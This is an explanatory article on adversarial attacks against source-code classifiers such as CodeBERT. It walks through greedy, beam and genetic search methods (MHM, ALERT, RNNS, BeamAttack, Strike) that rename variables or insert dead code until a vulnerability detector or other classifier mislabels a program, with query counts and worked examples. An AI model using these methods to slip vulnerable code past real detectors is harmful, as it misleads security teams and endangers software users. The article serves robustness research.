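# Attack success rate as a measure of robustness: greedy and genetic search attacks on source-code classifiers

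## What do these attacks target, and what may they change?

A source-code classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a program from its text, for example as "vulnerable" or "safe". An adversarial attack rewrites the program without changing what it does, submits the new version, and repeats this until the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model. To test it, they attack programs that it labels correctly and report the attack success rate, which is the share of those programs on which the attack succeeded. A high rate counts as evidence that the classifier is fragile.

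The outcome of these attacks matters for both security and everyday use. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes the risk that an attacker could leave a vulnerability in a program and still have a detector classify it as safe. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that teams name their variables in different ways, so a classifier that works for only one naming style is of little use to teams that use another.

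### Tasks and datasets

Most experiments use one of four tasks. In vulnerability detection, the classifier labels a single function as vulnerable or not. The usual dataset is Devign, which holds 27,318 C functions from two open-source projects, the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, trained a classifier on Devign that reached only 63.76% accuracy. According to Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, 54% of the functions are non-vulnerable, so always answering "safe" would not do much worse. The OWASP Benchmark, a Java test suite for evaluating vulnerability detectors, is far easier, and Du and colleagues reached 98.70% on it with a classifier of the same type. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial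 Attacks on Deep Code Models*, used Juliet, a suite of C test cases, and ran rewritten programs from its executable part to check their behaviour.

Clone detection labels two pieces of code as equivalent in function or not. BigCloneBench, the standard dataset, has more than six million true pairs of Java methods and 260,000 false ones. Yang and colleagues cut it down to a balanced sample of 90,102 training pairs and 4,000 test pairs, which Du and colleagues reused. An attack normally rewrites only one member of the pair.

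In authorship attribution, the label is the programmer's name. The dataset is small and comes from Google Code Jam, a programming contest. It began with ten files from each of 70 programmers, but Yang and colleagues removed some that were C++ rather than Python. That left 660 files, of which 132 are used for testing. The fourth task is to classify programs by the problem they solve. Its dataset, Java250, has solutions to 250 problems from two online judge sites, with 62,500 programs for training and 12,500 for testing.

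### Models

These attacks often target CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 robustness studies and found CodeBERT in 15 and GraphCodeBERT in 12, the two highest counts. CodeT5, which is newer, appeared in 6, fewer than several older designs. CodeBERT learned from code and natural-language descriptions, partly by filling in blanked-out words. GraphCodeBERT has the same architecture but also uses the program's data flow, meaning which variable gets its value from which. CodeT5 can generate text as well as classify it. All three are old and small compared with the leading models of 2026, but Duan and colleagues still used CodeBERT and CodeT5 as targets in September 2026.

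Each of these models starts out general, and researchers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on one task, such as detecting vulnerabilities or identifying a program's author. "CodeBERT" in a table of results therefore refers to a different victim model for each task, and often for each research group. On the Google Code Jam data, Yang and colleagues' CodeBERT classifier reached 90.35% accuracy, while Wen and colleagues' reached 82.58%.

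### Behaviour-preserving rewrites

A behaviour-preserving rewrite changes a program's text but not what it computes. *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to define an adversarial example formally. Let x be a program that the victim model correctly labels y. A program x′ is an adversarial example for x if it obeys the rules of the programming language, produces the same output as x on every legal input, and the model gives it a label other than y. The first two conditions do not depend on the model. They matter because a program that behaves differently may deserve a different label, in which case the classifier has made no mistake.

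Yang and colleagues give a short example from Devign. The C function `buffer_empty` has one parameter, `buffer`, and one line of code, `return buffer->offset == 0;`. A victim model based on CodeBERT classified it correctly, but misclassified it after their attack renamed the parameter to `queue`. The attack left the function's name and the type `Buffer` unchanged, so it replaced only one word, in two places.

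Wen and colleagues show the same effect on a Java program that reads a list of numbers, counts how often each can be halved, and prints the smallest count. After they renamed the variable `count` to `nil`, the classifier assigned the program to a different contest problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that renaming has this effect because names correlate with labels in their data. In one program, renaming the variable `sushu` (Chinese pinyin for "prime number") to `maxindex` produced a wrong label. A name like `sushu` helps predict the label on ordinary test data, but the programmer could have picked any other name.

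Renaming is by far the most common rewrite. It appears in 86.5% of the studies that Asgari and colleagues reviewed, and Hort and colleagues found variable renaming in 25 of the 28 publications they collected. Three other kinds come up often:

- **Dead code** has no effect on the result. It may sit in a branch that never runs, such as `if(false){...}`, or define a variable that nothing uses. One attack in *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) adds lines like `char xpath_2[] = "err = sock_do_ioctl(net, sock, cmd, (unsigned long)&ktv);"`. To the compiler this is an unused string. To a classifier that works on text, it looks a lot like a system call.
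- **Changed control structures** express the same logic in another form, for instance a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop, or a `switch` in place of a chain of `if` statements.
- **Reordered statements** swap places when neither depends on the other.

These rewrites are harder to get right than they look. In a `for` loop, a `continue` statement jumps to the step that updates the counter. A careless translation into a `while` loop puts that step at the end of the body, where `continue` skips it, and the program may then run forever. To measure how common such errors are, Hort and colleagues took 39 supposedly behaviour-preserving rewrites from the published code of four earlier projects, applied each to functions from Devign, and inspected up to 20 results per rewrite by hand. They found at least one change in behaviour for 23 of the 39. If an attack used those 23, some of its reported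 successes might not be adversarial examples.

Researchers also differ on what counts as behaviour. Du and colleagues combined eight common edits into a single attack, and one of them adds a log statement. Zhang and colleagues' strict definition requires equal output, so a line that prints something new would break it. Duan and colleagues have a language model write the dead code, the new control structures and the reordered statements. They discard candidates that do not parse, and reorderings that move a statement past another one it appears to depend on. But most datasets contain isolated functions that nobody can run, so they claim no formal equivalence and tested actual behaviour only on Juliet.

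The kind of rewrite also doesn't fully determine which errors an attack exposes. For clone detectors, *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) reports that different constructions within one family of rewrites can expose different errors, even when the number and locations of the edits are the same.

### What makes a renaming safe

Renaming is easier to control, and many of the attacks allow nothing else. Yang and colleagues rename only local variables, which the code snippet itself defines. A global variable or a library function is defined elsewhere, and that definition would keep the old name. The new name must be valid in the language, which rules out keywords, and must not already be in the code, since two variables with the same name could merge or hide each other. They also skip any variable that shares its name with a field of a data structure, because the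 replacement could rename the field by mistake.

The attack has to rename every occurrence of the variable. This constraint also helps the attacker because, as *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) points out, a single renaming alters the input in several places and the code still compiles.

Zhang and colleagues tried an attack without such rules. They ran a genetic attack designed for English sentences, which replaces words freely, against a code classifier. It changed the label for 92.5% of the programs, but only 11.1% of those rewritten programs were valid code.

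### What the attacker can see

A white-box attack has full access to the victim model, including its parameters. It can therefore compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the model's error. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* describes this as the reverse of training, because the attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the program. Gradients are harder to use on code because a variable name can't be changed by a small amount. The method also needs a model that encodes each name as one unit, and Yang and colleagues note that CodeBERT does not, since it splits `index2dict` into `index`, `2` and `dict`.

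A black-box attack can use only the model's answers to the programs it submits, and each submission is one query. The answer usually consists of the predicted label and a confidence score for every possible label, say 0.83 for "vulnerable" and 0.17 for "safe". Most black-box attacks try to lower the true-label confidence, which is the score of the correct label. The prediction flips when any other label's score overtakes it. With two labels this happens once the true-label confidence drops below one half, but with 250 labels the correct label can still rank first with a much lower score.

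Most greedy and genetic attacks on code are black-box. Du and colleagues compared only black-box attacks because attackers often can't access a model's internals in practice, and because a white-box attack made for one model may not work on another. The number of queries an attack needs also matters. Yang and colleagues point out that many models run on remote servers, where a long series of queries costs money and may look suspicious.

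An attacker must know the true label to lower the model's confidence in it, and in the experiments the dataset supplies that label. Duan and colleagues say they are testing robustness under controlled conditions and do not claim to have evaded a real service without labels. Knowing the label is realistic for some attackers, since a person who planted a vulnerability knows that it is there.

### Why the attacks need to search

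Suppose a program has m variables that the attack may rename, and a candidate pool of T new names for each. Every variable either keeps its name or takes one of the T others, so it has T + 1 options, and the variables together have (T + 1)^m combinations. One of these is the original program. The search space, meaning all the rewritten versions that the rules allow, therefore contains

(T + 1)^m − 1

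programs. Yang and colleagues keep 30 candidate names per variable. For a program with one variable that gives 30 rewrites, for two variables 31² − 1 = 960, and for ten variables about 8 × 10^14. At a thousand queries per second, the last figure would take roughly 26,000 years to work through. (The formula slightly overcounts when two pools share a name, because two variables cannot both take it.) If the attack may also insert dead code or change loops, each place where it can do so multiplies the number again.

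With ten variables and 30 candidate names, testing each renaming on its own takes only 300 queries. A prediction may stay the same in all 300 and still flip when several renamings are combined. There are too many combinations to test, so an attack must select which few hundred or few thousand programs to submit.

### An early answer: random proposals

Zhang and colleagues proposed one of the first black-box methods for this, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM). It is named after the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which draws samples from a distribution using a random walk. In MHM, the walk moves from one version of the program to the next, and the distribution gives more weight to versions for which the classifier has low confidence in the true label.

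Each round begins with a random choice among the variables and functions that the program declares, all with equal probability. MHM then draws a new name from a set of candidates, again with equal probability, leaving out names that the program already declares. It makes the replacement and queries the victim model. If p is the true-label confidence before the change and p′ the confidence after it, the decision depends on the ratio

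a = (1 − p′) / (1 − p).

When a is 1 or more, the confidence has fallen or stayed the same, and MHM keeps the new name. When a is below 1, MHM keeps the new name with probability a and otherwise restores the old one. Suppose the confidence is 0.90. A renaming that lowers it to 0.80 gives a = 0.20 / 0.10 = 2, so MHM accepts it. A renaming that raises it to 0.95 gives a = 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, so MHM accepts it half the time. Accepting some renamings that raise the confidence lets the search leave a dead end. MHM also accepts a rise of the same size more often as the attack lowers the confidence. At a confidence of 0.60, it accepts a rise of 0.05 with probability 0.875. If the classifier mislabels an accepted version, MHM records that version as an adversarial example.

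The full Metropolis-Hastings ratio also includes the probabilities of proposing each change and of proposing its reversal. Zhang and colleagues assume these are about equal and drop them.

In MHM's pseudocode, each round tests one new name, but the version in later comparisons seems to use more queries per round. Yang and colleagues, who used 30 candidates and stopped after 100 rounds, note that each round takes many queries. Du and colleagues used the same settings and recorded averages of up to 2,497 queries per program, far more than 100 rounds of one query each could produce. A trial by Yang and colleagues on 5% of the vulnerability test data gives some support for the 100-round limit, as more than 95% of MHM's successes came before that point.

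MHM chooses a variable and its new name without using the confidence score, which it uses only after making the change. It is therefore as likely to pick a variable that hardly affects the prediction as one the prediction depends on.

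## How does a greedy attack choose its rewrites?

A greedy attack uses confidence scores to choose which variable to rename and what to call it, two choices that MHM leaves to chance. It takes one variable at a time, gives it the name that most lowers confidence in the true label, and does not return to it. The main example is the first stage of ALERT (short for Naturalness Aware Attack), the attack that Yang and colleagues used to rename `buffer` to `queue`. ALERT's second stage, a genetic search, runs only if the greedy stage fails.

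### Proposing the names

MHM picks its new names from a fixed collection, regardless of the program. In the `buffer_empty` function, it replaced `buffer` with `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which also fooled the classifier but would look odd to anyone reading the code. ALERT instead gets its names from a masked language model, a model trained to fill in blanked-out words from their context.

The model splits longer names, such as `index2dict`, into pieces and proposes a ranked list of replacements for each piece. ALERT combines these replacements into 60 candidate names. It puts each candidate into the program and uses the model to compute an embedding of the new name, a list of numbers representing the name in its context. It then keeps the 30 candidates whose embeddings are most similar to that of the original name by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same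 direction.

ALERT repeats this for every occurrence of the variable, because the model's suggestions depend on the surrounding code. It merges the lists into one candidate pool and removes duplicates, keywords and other invalid names. A variable that occurs once therefore has at most 30 candidates, but one that occurs several times can have more.

None of these steps queries the victim model, but they do require a suitable language model. Yang and colleagues used the same pre-trained model that the victim was fine-tuned from, which an outside attacker might not know. Wen and colleagues used CodeBERT to propose names for all their victim models, including those based on CodeT5, so an exact match is not essential.

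To check whether the names look natural, Yang and colleagues asked four programmers to rate renamed variables in 100 C functions on a scale from 1 to 5. ALERT's names averaged close to 4 and MHM's about 2. When MHM drew from ALERT's candidate pool, its ratings were only slightly below ALERT's. The naturalness therefore comes almost entirely from the pool, not from how the attack searches it.

### Ranking the variables

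Before renaming anything, ALERT estimates how much the prediction depends on each variable. It replaces one occurrence of a variable with a marker for an unknown word, queries the victim model, and records how far the true-label confidence falls. For the token at position i in program c, the importance score is

IS(i) = M(c)[y] − M(c without i)[y]

where y is the true label, M(c)[y] is the victim model's confidence in that label, and "c without i" is the program with that one token masked. A positive score means that the token was helping the model reach the right answer. The score of a whole variable v is the sum over all the positions where it occurs:

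OIS(v) = Σ IS(i), for every position i of v.

Suppose the original confidence is 0.80 and a variable `a` occurs three times. Masking each occurrence on its own lowers the confidence to 0.74, 0.77 and 0.79, so the scores are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, which add up to 0.10. Another variable, `b`, occurs only once, and masking it lowers the confidence to 0.72, for a total of 0.08. ALERT renames `a` first, even though the most influential occurrence belongs to `b`. Yang and colleagues chose the sum because renaming a variable changes every occurrence, so a variable that matters little in any one place can matter a lot overall.

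The sum is an approximation. It adds up the effects of masking one occurrence at a time, whereas the attack changes all of them together. It also measures the effect of removing the old name, which may differ from the effect of replacing it with a particular new one.

The idea comes from attacks on models of ordinary text. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, list several ways to rank words by influence, including deleting each word, masking it, and using gradients if the attacker has access to them. They point out that starting with the most influential words keeps the total change small, because the attack is likely to succeed before it reaches the others.

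### Replacing them one at a time

ALERT now takes the variable with the highest score and tries every name in that variable's candidate pool. For each name, it renames all occurrences of the variable and queries the victim model. If the predicted label changes, the attack stops and returns that program. If no candidate changes the label, ALERT keeps the version with the lowest true-label confidence and moves to the variable with the next highest score. It tests the new candidates on top of the renamings it has already made.

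The greedy stage ends when it finds an adversarial example or has gone through all the variables. The pseudocode compares the candidates only with each other, not with the program before the renaming. Read literally, it renames a variable even if every available name raises the confidence.

### How many queries this takes

The greedy stage needs one query for the original program, one per occurrence for the ranking, and one per candidate name. If variable v occurs n(v) times and has T(v) candidates, the total is at most

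1 + Σ n(v) + Σ T(v).

For a program with ten variables that each occur four times and have 30 candidates, this gives 1 + 40 + 300 = 341 queries, while the search space contains about 8 × 10^14 rewrites. If the four occurrences of each variable produced entirely different lists of names, every pool would hold 120 candidates and the total would rise to 1,241 queries. The lists are likely to overlap, since they contain names for the same variable.

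The maximum number of queries grows in proportion to the number of variables, while the search space grows exponentially. An attack that succeeds early uses far fewer queries than the maximum, so a good ranking of the variables saves queries even if it doesn't produce more successes.

Du and colleagues counted the queries used by a similar attack, WIR-Random, which ranks variables by masking them and then tries up to 30 random names for each. It averaged between 248 and 283 queries per program on clone and vulnerability detection, depending on the victim model. The full ALERT attack, including its genetic stage, averaged between 2,264 and 2,798. The gap is smaller in Yang and colleagues' own results. Compared with a version of MHM that used the same candidate pool, ALERT's greedy stage alone needed 82.57% fewer queries and the full attack 49.62% fewer. The greedy stage therefore accounted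 for roughly a third of ALERT's queries.

### Where greedy search fails

In this example, a program has two variables, `a` and `b`, with two candidate names for each. The classifier has two labels, so the attack has to reduce its confidence in the correct label to below 0.5. The table gives made-up confidence scores for every combination of names.

| | `b` unchanged | `b` → `p` | `b` → `q` |
|---|---|---|---|
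| `a` unchanged | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| `a` → `x` | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| `a` → `y` | 0.70 | **0.45** | 0.62 |

Greedy search starts with `a`. Renaming it to `x` gives a confidence of 0.60 and renaming it to `y` gives 0.70, so the search keeps `x`. It then tries both names for `b` and gets 0.55 with `p` and 0.58 with `q`. The attack fails because no variables are left and the confidence is still above 0.5. Renaming `a` to `y` and `b` to `p` would have produced an adversarial example with a confidence of 0.45, but greedy search never tested that program because it had already discarded `y`.

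The effect of renaming one variable depends on the names of the others. Renaming `b` to `p` lowers the confidence by 0.08 when `a` keeps its name, by 0.05 when `a` has been renamed to `x`, and by 0.25 when `a` has been renamed to `y`. Choosing the best name for each variable separately would give the lowest possible confidence if each renaming always had the same effect, but this isn't guaranteed in a neural network. Yang and colleagues added the genetic stage because greedy search can get stuck in a local optimum, a version that is the best among its neighbours but not the best overall.

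The attack's outcome can also depend on the order in which it renames `a` and `b`. If it had started with `b`, it would have chosen `p` (0.72 against 0.75), then tried both names for `a` and found the successful pair. The importance ranking put `a` first because `a` has the larger effect on its own. Ranking by individual effect is usually sensible, but here it leads to failure.

### Ranking by trial replacement

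Later greedy attacks change different parts of this procedure. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, propose a method called RNNS, which ranks variables by giving them real names instead of masking them. It replaces each variable with 16 preset names, one after another, and records the confidence scores for all labels. For each label it computes the variance of the 16 scores, and then it averages these variances over the C labels:

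uncertainty(v) = (1/C) Σ variance(scores for label i), for i = 1 to C.

The attack renames the variable with the highest variance first. This ranking takes 16 queries per variable however often the variable occurs, so it needs fewer queries than ALERT's ranking for variables with more than 16 occurrences and more for the rest. It also changes all occurrences of a variable together, as the attack does. But variance does not distinguish rises in confidence from falls, so a variable can rank high because some of the preset names made the model more confident in the correct label.

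RNNS also chooses its candidates differently. It collects a large set of variable names from public code and computes an embedding for each. In the first round it tests the 60 names closest to the original. If one of them produces a new lowest confidence, RNNS keeps it and notes the direction in which the embedding moved from the old name to the new one. The next round looks for names around a point a little further in that direction, called the search seed:

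seed = E(current name) + Δ

Here E gives the embedding of a name and Δ is a running average of the earlier moves, with a weight of 0.2 on the latest move. The reasoning is that if moving from one name to another lowered the confidence, names further along the same line may lower it more. Picking the 60 names takes no queries, but testing each one takes a query, so one variable can use 360 queries over the maximum of six rounds, in addition to the 16 for the ranking.

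Attacks that succeed early keep the average well below that. Across 18 victim models, RNNS averaged between 344 and 1,122 queries per program, and for 13 of the 18 it used fewer than the full ALERT attack. Unlike ALERT's pseudocode, RNNS accepts a name only if the confidence reaches a new low. It still can't undo a choice after moving to the next variable, so it could fail on the table above in the same way. Zhang, Ma and colleagues list the lack of backtracking as a limitation and expect that adding it would raise the success rate but require more queries.

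### Limiting how far the program may change

RNNS requires each new name to have a cosine similarity to the original name above 0.85 and a length that differs by fewer than four characters. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) applies similar limits to the whole program. It ranks tokens by masking them, takes a masked language model's top 50 suggestions for each, and tries these in turn. A rewritten program counts only if its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.5 and the attack has changed no more than 40% of the tokens.

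Jha and Reddy designed CodeAttack for models that translate, repair or summarise code, rather than for classifiers, and an attack succeeds if it lowers the quality of the output enough. CodeAttack may also add, remove or replace an operator, such as a bracket or a plus sign, which they compare to making a typing error. Such an edit can change what the program does or stop it from compiling. Wen and colleagues included a version in their benchmark that only renames variables, with the same similarity threshold but a much tighter limit of 0.1 on the amount of change.

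A limit of this kind removes programs from the search space, so it can never help an attack that tests every combination. It can either help or hurt a greedy attack. If a similarity limit ruled out the name `x` in the table, greedy search would have to choose `y` and would then succeed with `p`.

### Keeping several versions

Beam search avoids the trap more reliably by keeping the best k versions after each step, where k is the beam width. With a width of 2, the attack on the example program keeps both `x` (0.60) and `y` (0.70) after the first variable. It then tries `p` and `q` on each of them and finds the pair that gives 0.45. Greedy search submits four rewrites of this program, and beam search submits at most six. Roth and colleagues note that greedy search is beam search with a width of one, and that wider beams find better solutions but take longer. Wider beams can still miss some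 solutions. If `a` had a third candidate name that scored 0.65, a beam of two would have dropped `y`.

BeamAttack, which Du and colleagues developed after comparing five existing attacks, combines this idea with a different ordering, grouping variables by the type of statement in which they appear. To find out which types matter, they ran MHM on CodeBERT classifiers, letting it rename up to three identifiers from a single statement type. In clone detection, MHM succeeded on 26.05% of the programs when it renamed identifiers in `for` statements, but only 11.26% for `return` statements. In vulnerability detection, the success rate was highest for `if` statements, at 21.07%, and lowest for `throw` statements, at 7.37%. They suggest that `if` statements matter there because programs often use them to validate input, and a missing check can make a program vulnerable.

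BeamAttack works through the groups in the resulting order. In each round, it finds the best of 30 candidate names for each variable in the current group, in every version in the beam. It then compares the new versions with the previous ones and keeps the best two for clone detection or the best three for vulnerability detection. The candidate names come from a masked language model, as in ALERT, but BeamAttack regenerates them each time because earlier renamings have changed the context. Variables within a group have no fixed order, so after renaming one, the search can continue with whichever of the others works best.

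After the last group, BeamAttack revisits the variables it has already renamed, because a name it rejected early may be the best choice now that other names have changed. In the example, this step alone would be enough for greedy search to succeed. Starting from `x` and `p`, it would try renaming `a` again and find that `y` now gives 0.45.

BeamAttack had a higher success rate than the full ALERT attack in all 18 combinations of model, task and dataset, six of which were in code summarisation. It averaged 1,690 queries per program, compared with 1,920 for ALERT. BeamAttack's average excludes the earlier experiments that established the order of the statement types.

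### Accepting a step that doesn't help

Strike, the 2026 attack by Duan and colleagues, first makes structural changes such as inserting dead code. If these don't change the label, it renames variables without ranking them by importance. At each step it tries every candidate name for every variable not yet renamed, and makes the single replacement that gives the lowest confidence.

Testing every candidate name for every remaining variable at each step is thorough but takes many queries. With ten variables and 30 candidates each, the first step takes 300 queries, the second takes 270, and the full search takes up to 1,650. ALERT's greedy stage would use 300 queries on the same candidates, plus those needed to rank the variables.

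Strike makes the best available replacement even if that replacement leaves the confidence unchanged or raises it. Suppose the confidence is 0.60 and the best renaming gives 0.62. An attack that accepts only improvements would stay at 0.60, but Strike accepts the renaming, and the next one may lower the confidence to 0.48. Strike stops after two steps in a row without improvement, or when it has renamed every variable, and returns the best version it found. MHM also accepts some changes that raise the confidence, but at random, while Strike accepts them only when nothing better is available.

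Strike's rule wouldn't help with the program in the table. Strike's first step would compare all four single renamings and choose `x`, its second would choose `p`, and both lower the confidence. The rule lets Strike continue when every next step looks bad, but here the search goes wrong because the first step looks good. Like ALERT's greedy stage, Strike never renames the same variable twice.

### How much the order matters

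Wen and colleagues tested five ways of ordering the variables to rename, using the same beam search of width 2 on three models and four tasks. Two orderings ranked variables by masking, as ALERT does, and two by trial replacement, as RNNS does. In each pair, one ranked the variables once at the start and the other ranked them again after every renaming. The fifth ordering was random.

The test used two kinds of candidate pool. The token-based pool follows ALERT and compares the old name with the new one. The code-based pool compares the embeddings of the whole program before and after the renaming, and keeps up to 90 names per variable instead of 30. The table shows average attack success rates (ASR) and the number of queries relative to the ordering that used the fewest. The query counts average tens of thousands, far more than in the other studies, so the ratios are more informative.

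| Ordering | ASR, token-based | Queries | ASR, code-based | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, once | 46.10% | 1.00 | 52.32% | 1.00 |
| Trial replacement, once | 46.55% | 1.05 | 52.48% | 1.05 |
| Masking, updated | 46.67% | 1.25 | 52.87% | 1.19 |
| Trial replacement, updated | 47.39% | 3.68 | 53.44% | 2.85 |
| Random | 45.88% | 1.17 | 51.40% | 1.21 |

The largest gap in attack success rate is 2.04 percentage points, between updated trial replacement and random order with code-based names, but updated trial replacement uses more than twice as many queries. ALERT's method, masking once, beats random order by only 0.22 points with one pool of names and 0.92 with the other. It uses about 15% to 17% fewer queries than random order, so its main benefit is finding the successful renamings sooner.

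One likely reason for the small differences is that the attack tries to rename every variable, whatever the order, unless it succeeds first. The order then matters only because it determines which new names are already in place when the attack chooses the next one. This can decide whether the attack succeeds on a single program, as in the example with `a` and `b`, but still have little effect on the average success rate. Two orderings with nearly the same success rate may also succeed on different programs.

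Single tasks show somewhat larger gaps. In authorship attribution with code-based names, random order reached 60.85% and updated masking 65.06%. But that test set has only 132 programs, and the models classified roughly 100 of them correctly before the attack, so the gap is about four programs per model. The beam may also have reduced the effect of the ranking, since keeping a second version lets the search recover from a poor order. Plain greedy search keeps only one version, so it could depend more on the ranking.

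## How does a genetic attack search, and what can it find that greedy search misses?

A genetic attack works on several rewritten versions of a program at once. In each round it combines and alters these versions, queries the victim model on the results, and keeps the ones that give the lowest confidence in the true label. Unlike ALERT's greedy stage, it can rename the same variable more than once, so it can revise an early choice.

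Genetic search came to source code from other fields. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes GenAttack, an earlier black-box attack that evolved a population of small changes to images. For ordinary text, Roth and colleagues describe two genetic attacks. One combines two versions of a document by picking each word at random from either version, while the other cuts both versions at some point and joins a piece of each. ALERT also cuts and joins, but it works on lists of variable names.

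### How ALERT's genetic stage works

The genetic stage begins only after greedy search has failed. It represents each version of the program as a chromosome, a list that pairs every variable with its name in that version. For a program with two variables, ⟨a: x, b: p⟩ renames `a` to `x` and `b` to `p`, while ⟨a: a, b: p⟩ leaves `a` unchanged. Each pair is a gene. The attack's current chromosomes form its population, which has as many chromosomes as the program has variables.

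ALERT builds the first population from the names that greedy search chose. Each starting chromosome, or seed, contains one of those names and leaves the other variables unchanged. If greedy search settled on `x` for `a`, `y` for `b` and `z` for `c`, the seeds are

⟨a: x, b: b, c: c⟩, ⟨a: a, b: y, c: c⟩ and ⟨a: a, b: b, c: z⟩.

The program that greedy search ended with, which has all three new names, is not among them.

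In every round, ALERT produces 64 new chromosomes, called children. It makes each child by crossover with probability 0.7 and by mutation with probability 0.3. Crossover picks a random cut position and joins one chromosome's genes before the cut to another chromosome's genes after it. For example, crossing ⟨a: x, b: y, c: c⟩ with ⟨a: x, b: b, c: z⟩ at a cut after the second gene produces ⟨a: x, b: y, c: z⟩. Mutation picks a random variable in one chromosome and gives it a random name from that variable's candidate pool.

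ALERT then scores the children by their fitness, which is the fall in true-label confidence:

fitness(c′) = M(c)[y] − M(c′)[y]

Here c is the original program and c′ is the rewritten one. Selection combines the children with the old population and keeps only as many of the fittest chromosomes as the old population had. The search runs for 10 rounds or five rounds per variable, whichever is larger.

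In Yang and colleagues' pseudocode, the attack runs every round and then returns the chromosome with the highest fitness. An implementation that checks each child's predicted label could stop at the first success and save queries. With more than two labels, it could also succeed where the pseudocode fails. In authorship attribution, for example, the classifier might give the true author a confidence of 0.35 on one version of a program and every other author less, while on a second version it gives the true author 0.40 and somebody else 0.45. Of these two, the pseudocode would return the first because it has the higher fitness, even though only the second is an adversarial example.

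Crossover also needs a check for duplicate names. If the pools for `a` and `b` share a name, a child can end up with that name for both variables, which the rules for safe renaming forbid. The published description of crossover doesn't mention such a check.

### The two-variable example again

In the example from the previous section, greedy search renamed `a` to `x` and then `b` to `p`, and stopped at a confidence of 0.55. It missed the successful pair, `y` and `p`, which gives 0.45. The genetic stage therefore starts from two seeds: ⟨a: x, b: b⟩, with confidence 0.60 and fitness 0.20, and ⟨a: a, b: p⟩, with confidence 0.72 and fitness 0.08.

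Neither seed contains `y`, so crossover between them can't find the pair. It can only produce ⟨a: x, b: p⟩, which greedy search has already tested, or the original program. Mutation can bring `y` back. If it picks the second seed, the variable `a` and the name `y`, the child is ⟨a: y, b: p⟩ and the label flips.

If mutation picks chromosomes, variables and names with equal probability, each child has a 0.3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.0375 chance of being the successful program. The round has 64 children, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9625^64, or about 91%.

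If the first round misses the successful pair, the second seed will probably not survive selection. Its fitness of 0.08 is far below that of ⟨a: x, b: p⟩ (0.25) and ⟨a: x, b: q⟩ (0.22), both of which the first round is likely to produce. The search can still succeed, since ⟨a: x, b: p⟩, where greedy search ended, is also one mutation away from the successful pair.

### How many versions it can test

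Each child takes one query, and a program with m variables gets up to

64 × max(10, 5m)

children, plus m queries for the seeds. The table compares this with the greedy stage, again assuming 30 candidate names per variable.

| Variables | Possible rewrites | Names tested by greedy search | Genetic children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 640 |
| 2 | 960 | 60 | 640 |
| 3 | 29,790 | 90 | 960 |
| 10 | about 8 × 10^14 | 300 | 3,200 |

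If a program has only one variable, the genetic stage can't add anything. Greedy search has already tried every name in the pool, so if none of them changed the label, the search space contains no adversarial example. The population is a single chromosome, crossover can only copy it, and mutation draws from the names that have just failed. Unless the implementation caches earlier results or skips such programs, it uses 640 queries to retest those names. `buffer_empty` has only one variable, so the greedy stage must have found `queue`.

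With two variables, greedy search leaves 900 of the 960 rewrites untested. Testing all 900 would find an adversarial example among them if one exists. The genetic stage makes at most 640 queries, some of them repeats, so it can miss one.

An exhaustive test becomes impossible only with more variables. For ten variables, the genetic stage adds 3,200 children to the greedy stage's 341 queries in the earlier example, so the full attack could use about 3,550 queries. The extra children still cover only a tiny part of the search space, so their benefit depends on which part they cover.

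Suppose that greedy search ended at a program where the attack would succeed if one particular variable had one particular other name. Suppose also that every chromosome in the population matches that program. Each child then has a chance of 0.3 × 1/10 × 1/30, or 1 in 1,000, of being the successful program, and 3,200 children would include it with a probability of about 96%. But testing every change of one name would find it with certainty in about 300 queries. BeamAttack does something similar when it revisits the variables it has already renamed.

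Random search becomes more useful when success requires two changes together. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and with 29 other names for each variable there are 45 × 29 × 29, or nearly 38,000, ways to change two names at once. The genetic stage can't test them all, but it may find a successful pair in steps. It can make one change, keep the result because it lowers the confidence a little, and make the other change in a later round. Crossover can also combine two chromosomes that each have one of the changes. But if each change raises the confidence on its own, selection will probably discard versions with only one of them, and the genetic search can get stuck much as greedy search does.

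### Starting from the greedy results

Seeding saves time because the attack starts with the names that worked best in the greedy stage, and crossover can combine them quickly. Each child inherits from two parents, so the number of renamings in a chromosome can at most double per round, from one to two, then four, then eight. Combining all ten greedy names therefore takes at least four of the 50 available rounds.

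Crossover can also leave out some of the greedy renamings. If ten variables each have one greedy name, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of original and greedy names. Greedy search passed through only eleven of these, including the original program, because it added the names in a fixed order and never removed any. If a later renaming made an earlier one counterproductive, the genetic stage can drop the earlier one.

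A well-chosen starting population also helps in other constrained problems. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) presents a genetic attack for classifiers whose inputs must obey fixed rules. The attack starts from copies of the original input because they worked better than random examples in preliminary tests. The original already obeys the rules, so it is easier to find altered versions that also obey them. This supports ALERT's seeds only indirectly, since copies of the original contain no information from an earlier search.

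The drawback is a lack of variety. For ten variables, the starting population contains only ten of the 300 candidate names, and the other 290 can enter only by mutation. About 960 of the 3,200 children (30%) are mutations, so each candidate name is tried about three times on average, each time alongside the names already in its chromosome. The search may therefore miss a name that works only in one rare combination.

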